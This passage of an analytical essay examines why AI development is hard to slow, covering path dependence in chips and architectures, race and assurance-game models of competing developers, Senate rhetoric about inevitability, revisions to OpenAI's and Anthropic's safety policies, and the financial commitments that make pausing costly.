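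Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had a good algorithm for training these networks by the 1980s, but processors then did only a few operations at once and were far too slow. Graphics chips, developed for video games, do many simple operations at the same time. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned, among other things, to recognise cats. A year later Adam Coates and colleagues trained networks of a similar size on three machines with graphics chips. On Hooker's account, neural networks succeeded after decades of failure because chips designed for games happened to suit them.

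The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, fits these chips even better. Earlier language models usually processed a sentence one word at a time, so the chip had to finish each step before starting the next. In training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once, using a mechanism called attention to relate them to one another. Most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers, which graphics chips do very quickly. As more groups chose transformers, programmers wrote faster routines for attention, and in 2022 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, announced a chip with a component called the Transformer Engine. These improvements gave later groups another reason to choose the transformer.

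In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao proposed Mamba, a design that needs much less computation than attention when a text is very long, but they had to write special routines to make it fast on graphics chips. The following year they simplified its mathematics so that the chips' multiplication circuits could do most of the computation. They overcame part of the difficulty of switching by making Mamba more like attention. Still, two researchers managed this within about a year, which would hardly be possible if AI were as firmly locked in as a national railway gauge.

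Transformers may instead have won on merit. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that in seventy years of AI research, methods that make good use of growing computing power have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the subject. If he is right, running well on cheap chips is a large part of what makes a method good, and calling it luck is misleading. Nobody has given the neglected methods the same money, chips and years of work, which would be needed to settle the matter. Arthur had the same problem with cars. He cited engineering studies suggesting that steam cars might have matched or beaten petrol cars with proper development, but the development had gone into petrol cars.

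### Whether AI research has narrowed

If increasing returns are at work, researchers should be concentrating on fewer topics and methods. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos used the text of AI preprints, papers posted online before peer review, to measure how widely the field spread over different subjects. They found that the field's diversity had recently stopped growing. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of subjects than academic papers, more often used methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and influenced other researchers more.

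Researchers also share benchmarks, standard sets of problems for comparing their systems. In a 2021 study, Bernard Koch and colleagues found that researchers working on a given task were increasingly using the same few data sets, many of them from a small number of elite institutions. Sharing benchmarks saves effort and makes results comparable. But someone with a new method has to do well on problems chosen with the old methods in mind, or explain to reviewers why the usual score doesn't matter.

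Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, describes how this works in science generally. Doctoral students spend years mastering existing methods, reviewers judge new work by the standards they learned, and funders ask for early results, which are easier to get with familiar tools. Mabrok compares science to someone who always walks downhill and ends up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. But his cases come from fields such as physics and biology, and he argues by analogy without measuring AI research.

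Evidence from the last two years is limited. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that a few frontier models and data sets dominate the field, but they take this from earlier work. A study in *Nature* by Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) covered 41 million papers in the natural sciences and found that scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but the range of topics they collectively studied was about 5% smaller. This finding is about scientists who use AI, and the range of topics in research on AI itself could be widening.

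Researchers seem to differ more in their opinions than in what they work on. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. Models have improved a great deal since, and some respondents may have changed their minds. But in Arthur's model, A is locked in when even people who prefer B work on A. The survey would be better evidence if respondents had also reported what they were working on and why.

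Even a clear narrowing of research could have a good reason. Chemists stopped studying phlogiston, the substance they once thought escaped from burning things, because they had found a better theory. Lock-in would be the more likely explanation if researchers stayed with the common method after it had stopped improving and a rival method had started to do better with less money.

### What exactly is locked in

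The design has changed considerably in the past few years. DeepSeek's V3 model, from late 2024, is a "mixture of experts", a network divided into many parts of which only a few work on any piece of text. It has 671 billion adjustable values but uses about 37 billion at a time. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn through trial and reward to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Hybrid models keep some attention layers and replace the rest with layers that need less computation. AI21 Labs' Jamba, released in 2024, used attention in one layer out of eight and Mamba in the others, and Nvidia replaced most of the attention layers in its Nemotron-H models in 2025.

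These changes don't fit a strict reading of Arthur's model, in which adopters keep what they first chose and can't mix the two technologies. AI developers train new models every few months and can replace one layer at a time. In Dosi's terms, the changes are mostly steps along a trajectory, but they show that developers will give up parts of the transformer when something cheaper works.

Customers do not seem tied to one supplier either. The company that set out to double its pull requests phased out one AI coding tool in favour of another while its use of AI kept growing. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* warns of new dependencies as AI agents take over software production, because specifications, tests and logs increasingly serve as the agents' instructions and working material. A company that reorganised its records around the agents would find it hard to go back to programming by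 hand. But a specification in plain English is easy to give to another supplier's model, so the company may depend on AI agents without depending on any one supplier.

AI development is more likely to be locked in to large-scale computing than to any one model design. Mixtures of experts need less computation for each word, but developers can use the savings to build larger models, and reasoning models use extra computation every time they answer. Both still learn from large amounts of data on chips that multiply tables of numbers. A method that needed quite different chips could not use twenty years of existing software, and it would also be at a disadvantage because of the money already invested in data centres. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) describes a similar process in energy, where technologies and institutions developed together and kept industrial economies on fossil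 fuels. Car makers greatly improved their engines during that time, but nearly all the engines still burned oil.

Computing could also become the weak point. As demand for chips and electricity grows, both get more expensive, just as hydroelectric power does once the good dam sites are taken. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises two recent accounts of how AI might gradually weaken human control because they include only feedback that reinforces the trend. Arthur's model with increasing returns has the same gap when applied directly to AI. If chips and power became scarce enough, a method that used far less of them could win adopters even from a rival with a large lead. The search for layers that need less computation suggests that developers already feel some of this pressure.

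The chips and software do not, however, require developers to aim for general capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also uses attention, and DeepMind trained it on Google's AI chips, which Google also uses for language models. A government could fund ten more projects like it without needing a new kind of computer or a new generation of engineers.

Generality, however, has increasing returns. A developer can spread the cost of training one general model over thousands of uses, and improvements made for programmers may also help lawyers. A hospital that wants software to summarise patient records may find a general model better and cheaper than anything a specialist firm could build for hospitals alone. Each time that happens, the specialist has fewer customers to pay for its next version. The specialist could still use the same chips, and perhaps even the same transformer,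 if it had enough buyers or public money.

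## Why rivals keep going when they would rather slow down

Rivalry could keep AI development going even if increasing returns did not. Suppose two newspapers have the same story about a government minister, and both editors would like another day to check it. Each knows the other may print tonight, and that nobody will want the story a day late. So both print tonight, and neither publishes before the other, though both have done less checking than they wanted.

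When two rival editors both rush a story into print, each may think a scoop is worth the risk of a mistake. She would then print even if she knew the other was waiting. Or each may prefer to wait, but not trust the other to wait too. A phone call between them would solve the problem only in the second case. Readers can't tell from the printed papers which case it was, and it is just as hard to tell with AI companies that say they would like to slow down.

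### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability to build AI, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. The team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because they never finish building their AI.

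Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't require hatred, since e would be just as high for a team that liked its rivals but would go bankrupt if it came second.

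Suppose nobody knows how able any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because an AI works with probability s whoever builds it, and the team prefers its own by e. But with n teams, it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, at

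s = μ/(en),

or they take every precaution if μ is at least as large as en. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own.

If two teams with μ and e both equal to 1 start at a safety level s of 0.8, each can gain by cutting its safety. A cut of 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning from 50% to 51%, which adds 0.008 to its expected payoff, while the extra danger subtracts 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting until s reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss from a further cut are both 0.005. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster is now 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken every precaution.

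Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own ability, the weakest take the biggest risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone knows everything, the ablest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e (or 1, if the lead is larger than e). If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions far enough to overtake. With μ equal to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

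| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting precautions. But adding teams can reduce the risk when ability matters much more than cutting corners. If μ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own ability, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut precautions then, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

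Every race in the table is more dangerous when teams know who is ahead. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing about this, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today developers publish scores on the same benchmarks and customers compare new models within days, so companies have a fair idea of who is ahead. Keeping results secret could reduce the danger, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

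The model assumes a single finishing line, whereas AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but they can help a company keep customers, for example by preventing its model from deleting their files. Everyone in the model agrees on how likely a disaster is, while real executives disagree, and those who think it least likely have the most reason to hurry. The teams in the model also cannot sign a treaty or drop out.

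The model by Armstrong and colleagues helps show whether replacing the people in charge would make the race safer. That depends on the source of e, which measures how much each team minds a rival winning. If e comes from dislike or pride, new leaders could make the race much safer. In the model, when two teams know nothing about their abilities, halving e from 1 to 0.5 removes the danger completely. But if e comes from investors who will desert whichever company finishes second, new leaders will face the same e as the old ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and steering research towards methods in which skimping on safety gains little.

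### When each would stop if the others did

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. In an assurance game, each side would rather stop if the other stops too, but does not want to stop alone. The payoffs below, invented for illustration, differ only in whether a company would rather have everyone stop or be the only one to continue.

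| The company | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | stops | 3 | 4 |
| continues | stops | 4 | 3 |
| continues | continues | 2 | 2 |
| stops | continues | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, the company's best choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will stop. If it puts the probability at p, stopping is worth 4p on average, and continuing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Stopping is therefore better when p is above two thirds.

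That threshold is hard to reach with several rivals. If a company has four rivals, and just one of them carrying on would defeat the purpose of stopping, it needs to be about 90% sure that each will stop, assuming they decide independently. In practice they would influence each other, since three companies that had already stopped would put pressure on the fourth.

A government can lower the threshold. If it compensates a company that stops alone, raising its payoff from 0 to 1, the threshold falls to 50%. A penalty of 1 for continuing would lower it to one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival will stop still prefers to continue. A penalty of 1.5 would turn the dilemma into an assurance game with a threshold of 50%, and a penalty above 2 would make companies stop whatever they expected their rivals to do.

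A prediction that AI can't be stopped can therefore come true because people believe it. Suppose two companies in the assurance game each think there is a 75% chance that the other will stop. Stopping is worth 3 and continuing is worth 2.75, so both stop. If a year of speeches about how nobody can stop AI lowers each company's estimate to 50%, stopping is worth 2 and continuing is worth 2.5, so both continue, and the speakers seem to have been right. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, the companies would have continued even without the speeches, and the speakers would have described the situation correctly.

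Executives' statements are poor evidence of whether they would stop if their rivals did. An executive who would stop has good reason to say so, but so does one who secretly wants their company to be the only one left in the race, since they lose nothing by saying it and might persuade a rival to stop. Agreeing to inspections would be more convincing, because inspections are a much greater burden for a company that intends to cheat than for one that means to stop.

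### Talk of inevitability in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined how people talked about AI at six "Oversight of AI" hearings, held by a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted passages by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead it.

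William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone could obtain the algorithms and send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same image at another hearing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement. Leach argues that the belief that AI development could not be stopped made legislating easier, since nobody has to solve an unpreventable problem.

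Dally's argument is about technology that already exists. Nobody can withdraw published algorithms, but training the next frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, many of them from Dally's own company, and a government can find out who buys them. His remark is a good reason to doubt that anyone could abolish AI, but a much weaker reason to doubt that anyone could slow frontier development.

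Blumenthal is also a less clear example than he seems. Leach concludes that Blumenthal thought legislation to slow or meaningfully shape AI would not happen. But in September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most powerful general-purpose models. He seems to have thought a pause unlikely but regulation possible. Those present were not unanimous either, since two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter that year asking for a six-month pause.

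Leach worked alone, studied a single subcommittee, and set out to look for the industry's influence. She illustrates each theme with selected passages but doesn't count how many speakers agreed or disagreed with it. She also says in one place that there were 16 participants, 10 of them from industry, and in another that there were 21. So inevitability was certainly a familiar idea at the hearings, but it's unclear how dominant it was, and even less clear whether Congress would have passed more laws without it.

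She sees a contradiction in witnesses who called AI unstoppable and also warned that heavy regulation would stall it. They may have meant that somebody will build AI regardless, but not necessarily an American company. Dally spoke at the hearings of preserving the American lead. Senators who believe China would overtake a slower United States have a reason not to slow down, whether or not they are right, just like the editor who expects the other paper to print.

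Governments elsewhere have talked in similar terms. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites a 2022 study in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach thought such visions could reinforce themselves, because investments require returns and politicians must keep their promises.

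Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three texts, one by people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to accelerate it, and one by an institute concerned with its present harms. They say all three camps treat the technology's course as predetermined, which narrows the policies governments consider. Their own descriptions don't fully support this, because they write that the first group calls for an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI, and that the institute thinks people can reshape or even reject it.

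### Competition as a filter

A country that stopped believing AI was inevitable might still have to build it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked on this problem as an academic. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that "military–economic competition" forces people to adopt technologies that defenders of human choice say they are free to refuse.

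Many groups can ignore a new technology until one group uses it to become richer or stronger. The others eventually have to adopt it too, or they lose land, trade or people to that group. This happens even if nobody wants the result, as long as some group tries the technology and the advantage is large.

Dafoe describes layers of pressure. A village can decide how to build its houses, but it needs resources to maintain its way of life, and this draws it into economic competition. Behind that competition is the possibility of war. People also anticipate these pressures. A government can buy weapons long before anyone attacks it, just as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the aeroplane to crash. Historians who study single decisions closely will find the ministers' opinions and ambitions, but may miss the threat that made some opinions more persuasive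 than others.

He says the argument applies better to broad trends over long periods than to particular designs, and that the pressure is weaker when groups are isolated or at peace. He accepts that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, although claims about falling behind an adversary still carry weight in politics. This pressure also favours only features that bring an advantage. If one army uses AI to plan its supplies, its neighbours may have to do the same, but a country can ban AI companions for children without putting itself at a military disadvantage.

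One of Dafoe's examples, which follows Thomas Hughes, is British electricity. Towns had their own power stations, which suited a tradition of local government, until the extra cost became too high and Britain adopted a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, but in 1926 Parliament set up the board that built the grid, and most of the grid was working by the mid-1930s. The case is therefore a better example of economic pressure than of military pressure. It also shows how long local preferences can delay such a change, since the towns kept their separate systems for decades.

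Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1868. The Japanese had used firearms widely in their sixteenth-century wars. In Dafoe's telling, the shogunate then gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot the technology. Samurai kept their position for more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated his guns and promised to return with more ships. Within fifteen years a revolution had ended the shogunate, and the new government tried to learn everything it could from Western industry.

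Historians doubt that the Japanese ever forgot how to make guns. Gunsmiths at Kunitomo and Sakai went on producing matchlocks, many domains kept schools of gunnery, and farmers fired guns to scare wild animals away from their crops. But Japan largely stopped using guns in war and improving them. It also had less reason to improve them, because the shoguns had defeated their rivals by 1615 and the country was at peace. So Japan probably gave up less than the popular story claims, and it no longer needed some of what it did give up.

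The case still supports Dafoe's argument about competition, including its limits. The shoguns could neglect guns because they had no equal at home and the sea kept foreign armies away. They lost that freedom when another power could cross the sea with much better weapons. But the policy lasted two centuries, which weakens the claim that such a technology "inevitably" wins, and a samurai who died in 1750 would have had no reason to consider the policy a failure.

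Frontier developers are not isolated from rivals as Japan was by the sea. A company that falls a few months behind may lose customers, and governments watch one another's models closely. But people could deliberately recreate another of the shoguns' advantages, their control of all the armies that mattered to them. An agreement among every country able to train frontier models would similarly leave no outsider to undermine a halt. Such an agreement would be hard to keep because, by Dafoe's mechanism, anyone who broke it would gain, but it would not be impossible.

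The interviewer asked whether talk of inevitability makes people feel powerless. Dafoe answered that people who want to change history need to know where the system will resist change, so that they can focus their effort where its effects will last. He also said he joined DeepMind partly because so much depends, at critical moments, on the ideas and character of the people present.

### How two companies rewrote their promises

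Competition has already changed what AI companies are willing to promise. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for models that could cause severe harm. The revised policy requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

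OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. The company gave its reason only briefly, under a heading about responding to shifts among frontier developers. The unstated argument seems to be that once a dangerous system is on the market, another with better safeguards adds little danger. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this clause.

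In an assurance game, a clause that lets a company relax its precautions if a rival cheats has some merit. The company loses less by being careful first, so it needs less confidence in its rivals to start. Rivals also know that they will not keep their advantage for long. If every company had to stay more protective than the one that provoked it, a company following the rule could not start a race to the bottom, but it could follow another company nearly all the way down. The least careful developer would effectively set the standard for everyone, and each company would decide for itself whether its adjustment was small enough not to matter.

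Anthropic had made a stronger promise in 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards a model would need as it became more capable. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. But Anthropic could revise the policy, and had said that it might do so if other developers were not keeping similar commitments.

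Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change by pointing to a collective action problem, in which the overall danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

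Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement, not all of which concern rivals. It wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in. It also wrote that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which found that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

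Even a company without competitors would struggle with unclear tests and state hackers. Competition makes both problems worse, because a company under less pressure could spend two years on a laboratory trial, which would give it better evidence and more time to improve its security. Politics matters too. Anthropic had hoped governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but complained that they moved slowly and put competitiveness and growth first.

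One weakness of the argument for staying in the race is that any company can use it. Anthropic may be right that the world is safer with a careful developer at the frontier. But if four companies each believe they are the careful one, all four will continue, and each can cite the other three as its reason. The argument also rests on the assumption that a pause would not affect what rivals did. There is some reason to doubt that, because companies copy one another's precautions, at least when the burden is small. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own early policy within a few months of the first version.

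Anthropic had the same chief executive when it made the promise and when it withdrew it. This favours a structural explanation, because the circumstances had changed more than the people. But it isn't decisive, because the directors had also learned how hard their tests were to interpret, and they withdrew the promise before they were forced to choose between keeping it and falling behind. A different board might have kept the promise and waited to see the consequences. Withdrawing a promise to pause also doesn't prevent a company from pausing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training later in 2026.

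The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its commitments to the industry-wide measures apply only when it "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it will grade itself on but does not treat as binding, and to report regularly on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases.

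A player in an assurance game would make the same kind of promise. The promise's value depends on how Anthropic could become confident about what its rivals are doing. Customers can test a rival's released model, but they cannot see which safeguards the rival applies to its internal models or how much testing it skipped. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would be for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers, probably with government backing.

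## How investment and dependence make stopping costly

The chemical company BASF lost its most important customer when the First World War ended. It had been making ammonia, which the German army needed for explosives, by reacting nitrogen with hydrogen under very high pressure. BASF opened its first large plant at Oppau in September 1913 and a second at Leuna in April 1917 (Stranges, 1984, *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*). By November 1918 the two plants could make 620 tonnes of ammonia a day.

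Thomas Hughes used what BASF did next to introduce the idea of technological momentum in a 1969 article. Farmers bought much of the ammonia as fertiliser, but BASF also had engineers who knew how to handle hydrogen at 200 atmospheres and wanted other uses for that skill. In the early 1920s they began making methanol. Then they turned to petrol, using a process the chemist Friedrich Bergius had invented for making oil from coal. BASF bought rights to the process in 1925 and later that year merged with seven other companies to form IG Farben. By 1931 Leuna could produce 300,000 tonnes of synthetic oil a year.

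By then new oil fields and the Depression had made ordinary petrol very cheap. Stranges puts the cost of synthetic petrol at more than double the price of imports. IG Farben had invested heavily and did not want to close the plant. In December 1933 the new Nazi government, which wanted Germany to produce its own fuel, guaranteed the company a price for ten years. Hughes argued that the commitment to coal petrol helped draw IG Farben towards the regime. Twelve plants made over three million tonnes of synthetic fuel in 1944 and supplied most of the German military's fuel during the war.

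So the war had paid for plants and skills that ordinary trade would not have supported. When it ended, the people who had these plants and skills judged new products partly by whether they could use them to make the products. Each product needed further plants and specialists, which the company then had to keep busy too. When customers would not pay enough, the company turned to the state. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, adds that an organisation's early technical choices shape its culture, so that it stops exploring alternatives.

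One man's enthusiasm is less likely to explain the German case because a British company did something similar without Carl Bosch or the Nazis. Bosch, BASF's chairman, had built up the ammonia business himself, and Stranges writes that he made coal petrol his "personal crusade" and overcame his executives' objections to the cost. Another chairman might have listened to them. But in Britain, Imperial Chemical Industries had high-pressure ammonia works at Billingham and too few buyers for fertiliser, and it opened a coal petrol plant there in 1935, after Parliament had promised a tax advantage.

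In 1945 the Allies banned Germany from making petrol out of coal. West Germany lifted the ban in 1951, but by then companies had converted the western plants to refine crude oil. The ban had ended the plants' original business, but cheap oil made refining viable, so much of the equipment stayed in use.

### How much AI companies have committed

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, the four largest builders of data centres, invested $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. The figures come from the *Financial Times*, as reported in Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. Until recently these companies could pay for their investments out of profits. In that quarter Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together invested $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in (negative free cash flow). A year earlier they had $36.4 billion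 left over. These quarterly results are unaudited.

They are therefore borrowing more. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and that Bank of America thinks the largest data-centre companies could invest $1.16 trillion in 2027. Most of them can afford to borrow, but Oracle is weaker. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that the ratings agency S&P Global had cut Oracle's debt rating to one step above junk by the summer.

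Anthropic has committed far more than it earns. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, as a CBS News report confirms, which Ya Libnan reprinted as *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). The company raised $81.3 billion in the sale. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives these figures from the prospectus, all of them unaudited:

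| Anthropic, unaudited | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $0.57 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.8 billion |
| Commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing | about $895.4 billion |
| Part of those commitments due within twelve months | $69.8 billion |

The commitments run until 2045, but Anthropic may be able to cancel some of them. A Reuters report on an earlier draft, which CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, put the total at $518 billion or more over ten years. For about 80% of that, Anthropic either could not cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the computing power. It could largely cancel its agreements with xAI, worth up to $84.5 billion, with 90 days' notice. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing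 Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that another estimate, of $807 billion, mixed commitments with spending that might never happen.

### What an owner loses by stopping

Money a company can't get back is no reason to continue, though people often say that a company has spent too much to stop. Suppose a company can build a data centre for $10 billion that will last five years and cost $1 billion a year to run. Ignoring interest, it needs $3 billion a year in revenue to break even. It expects $3.5 billion, so it builds. By opening day, the price of computing has fallen so far that the data centre can bring in only $1.5 billion a year.

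| Choice on opening day | Revenue over five years | Running costs | Total loss, with the $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it | $7.5 billion | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Close it | 0 | 0 | $10 billion |

The owner can't recover the $10 billion, so it should ignore that sum and run the data centre, because doing so brings in $2.5 billion more than it costs. It would do the same at any revenue above $1 billion a year, although nobody would have built the data centre expecting less than $3 billion a year. When revenue is between those two figures, companies stop building data centres but keep running the ones they have.

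If someone offered $3 billion for the chips, the owner should sell them. But the buyer would presumably use them elsewhere, so the sale would not reduce the total amount of computing.

Debt is different from money already spent, because the owner still has to repay it. Suppose the company borrowed $8 billion and must repay $1.6 billion a year. The data centre brings in only $0.5 billion a year after running costs, so the company will go bankrupt unless it has other income. Its managers therefore have a strong reason to look for more customers, even for uses they would once have turned down. If they fail and the company goes bankrupt, the lenders might sell the data centre for $2 billion to a new owner, who can keep it running at a profit.

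Contracts can have a similar effect. In the draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." When Anthropic has to pay for an hour of computing anyway, using that hour costs nothing extra, so it makes sense to find a use for it.

Some of Anthropic's financing also makes slow growth expensive. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, says Anthropic may pay the chip maker Broadcom with up to $42 billion of notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic's revenue does not meet agreed conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at a discount. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add about $1.7 billion a year in interest.

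### Whether Anthropic could afford to pause

A company can use the computing it pays for without training a more capable model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent at most 27% of its computing budget in the first half of 2026 on serving customers, and most of the rest on training, research and its own use of Claude. Anthropic also says customers want more computing than it can supply. If that is true, it could stop training for a while and sell the spare capacity. But it would risk losing customers once a rival had a better model, so competition does more than its computing contracts to keep it training.

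Anthropic could even survive a complete stop for a time. It had $131.8 billion at the end of September and received about $79.4 billion from the share sale, against $69.8 billion of commitments due within a year. Without any revenue, it could pay those commitments and have about $141 billion left for wages and other expenses. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the equipment, which is about one and a half times its revenue at the third quarter's pace. These contracts would make a long stop ruinous, and the length of stop Anthropic could afford shrinks as the equipment arrives.

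On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Amodei, promised to pace training for "as long as is necessary" and argued that a stronger financial position would help the company do so (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

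Anthropic's new shareholders cannot overrule Amodei and his co-founders, who together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote. But they can sell, and a low share price would make it harder to raise money for later commitments and make shares less attractive as pay for engineers. Several suppliers that earn money when Anthropic buys chips, including Broadcom and Nvidia, have also bought shares in it.

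But investors do not always want faster growth. The four large data-centre companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, largely because shareholders disliked the spending. Microsoft had just cut its spending target for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion, as Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* reports, while Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. Financial markets could slow AI down before any government does. But investors would be reacting to poor returns, so they would be less likely to object to a dangerous model that was profitable.

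Anthropic's contractual commitments make sense only if customers come to depend on AI much more than they do now. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), by a writer who works with large businesses, says many of them have only basic uses for AI and a handful of agents. These businesses could still go back to working without AI more easily than an American suburb built around cars could go back to trams.

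### How governments come to depend on AI spending

Governments can also lose from a slowdown. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software made up about 4% of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. The 92% figure overstates how much the country depended on AI, because the category includes ordinary office computers and the United States imports much of the equipment. Furman also thought that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have encouraged other investment. But a president facing an election would notice the lost investment in data centres well before the investment that replaced it.

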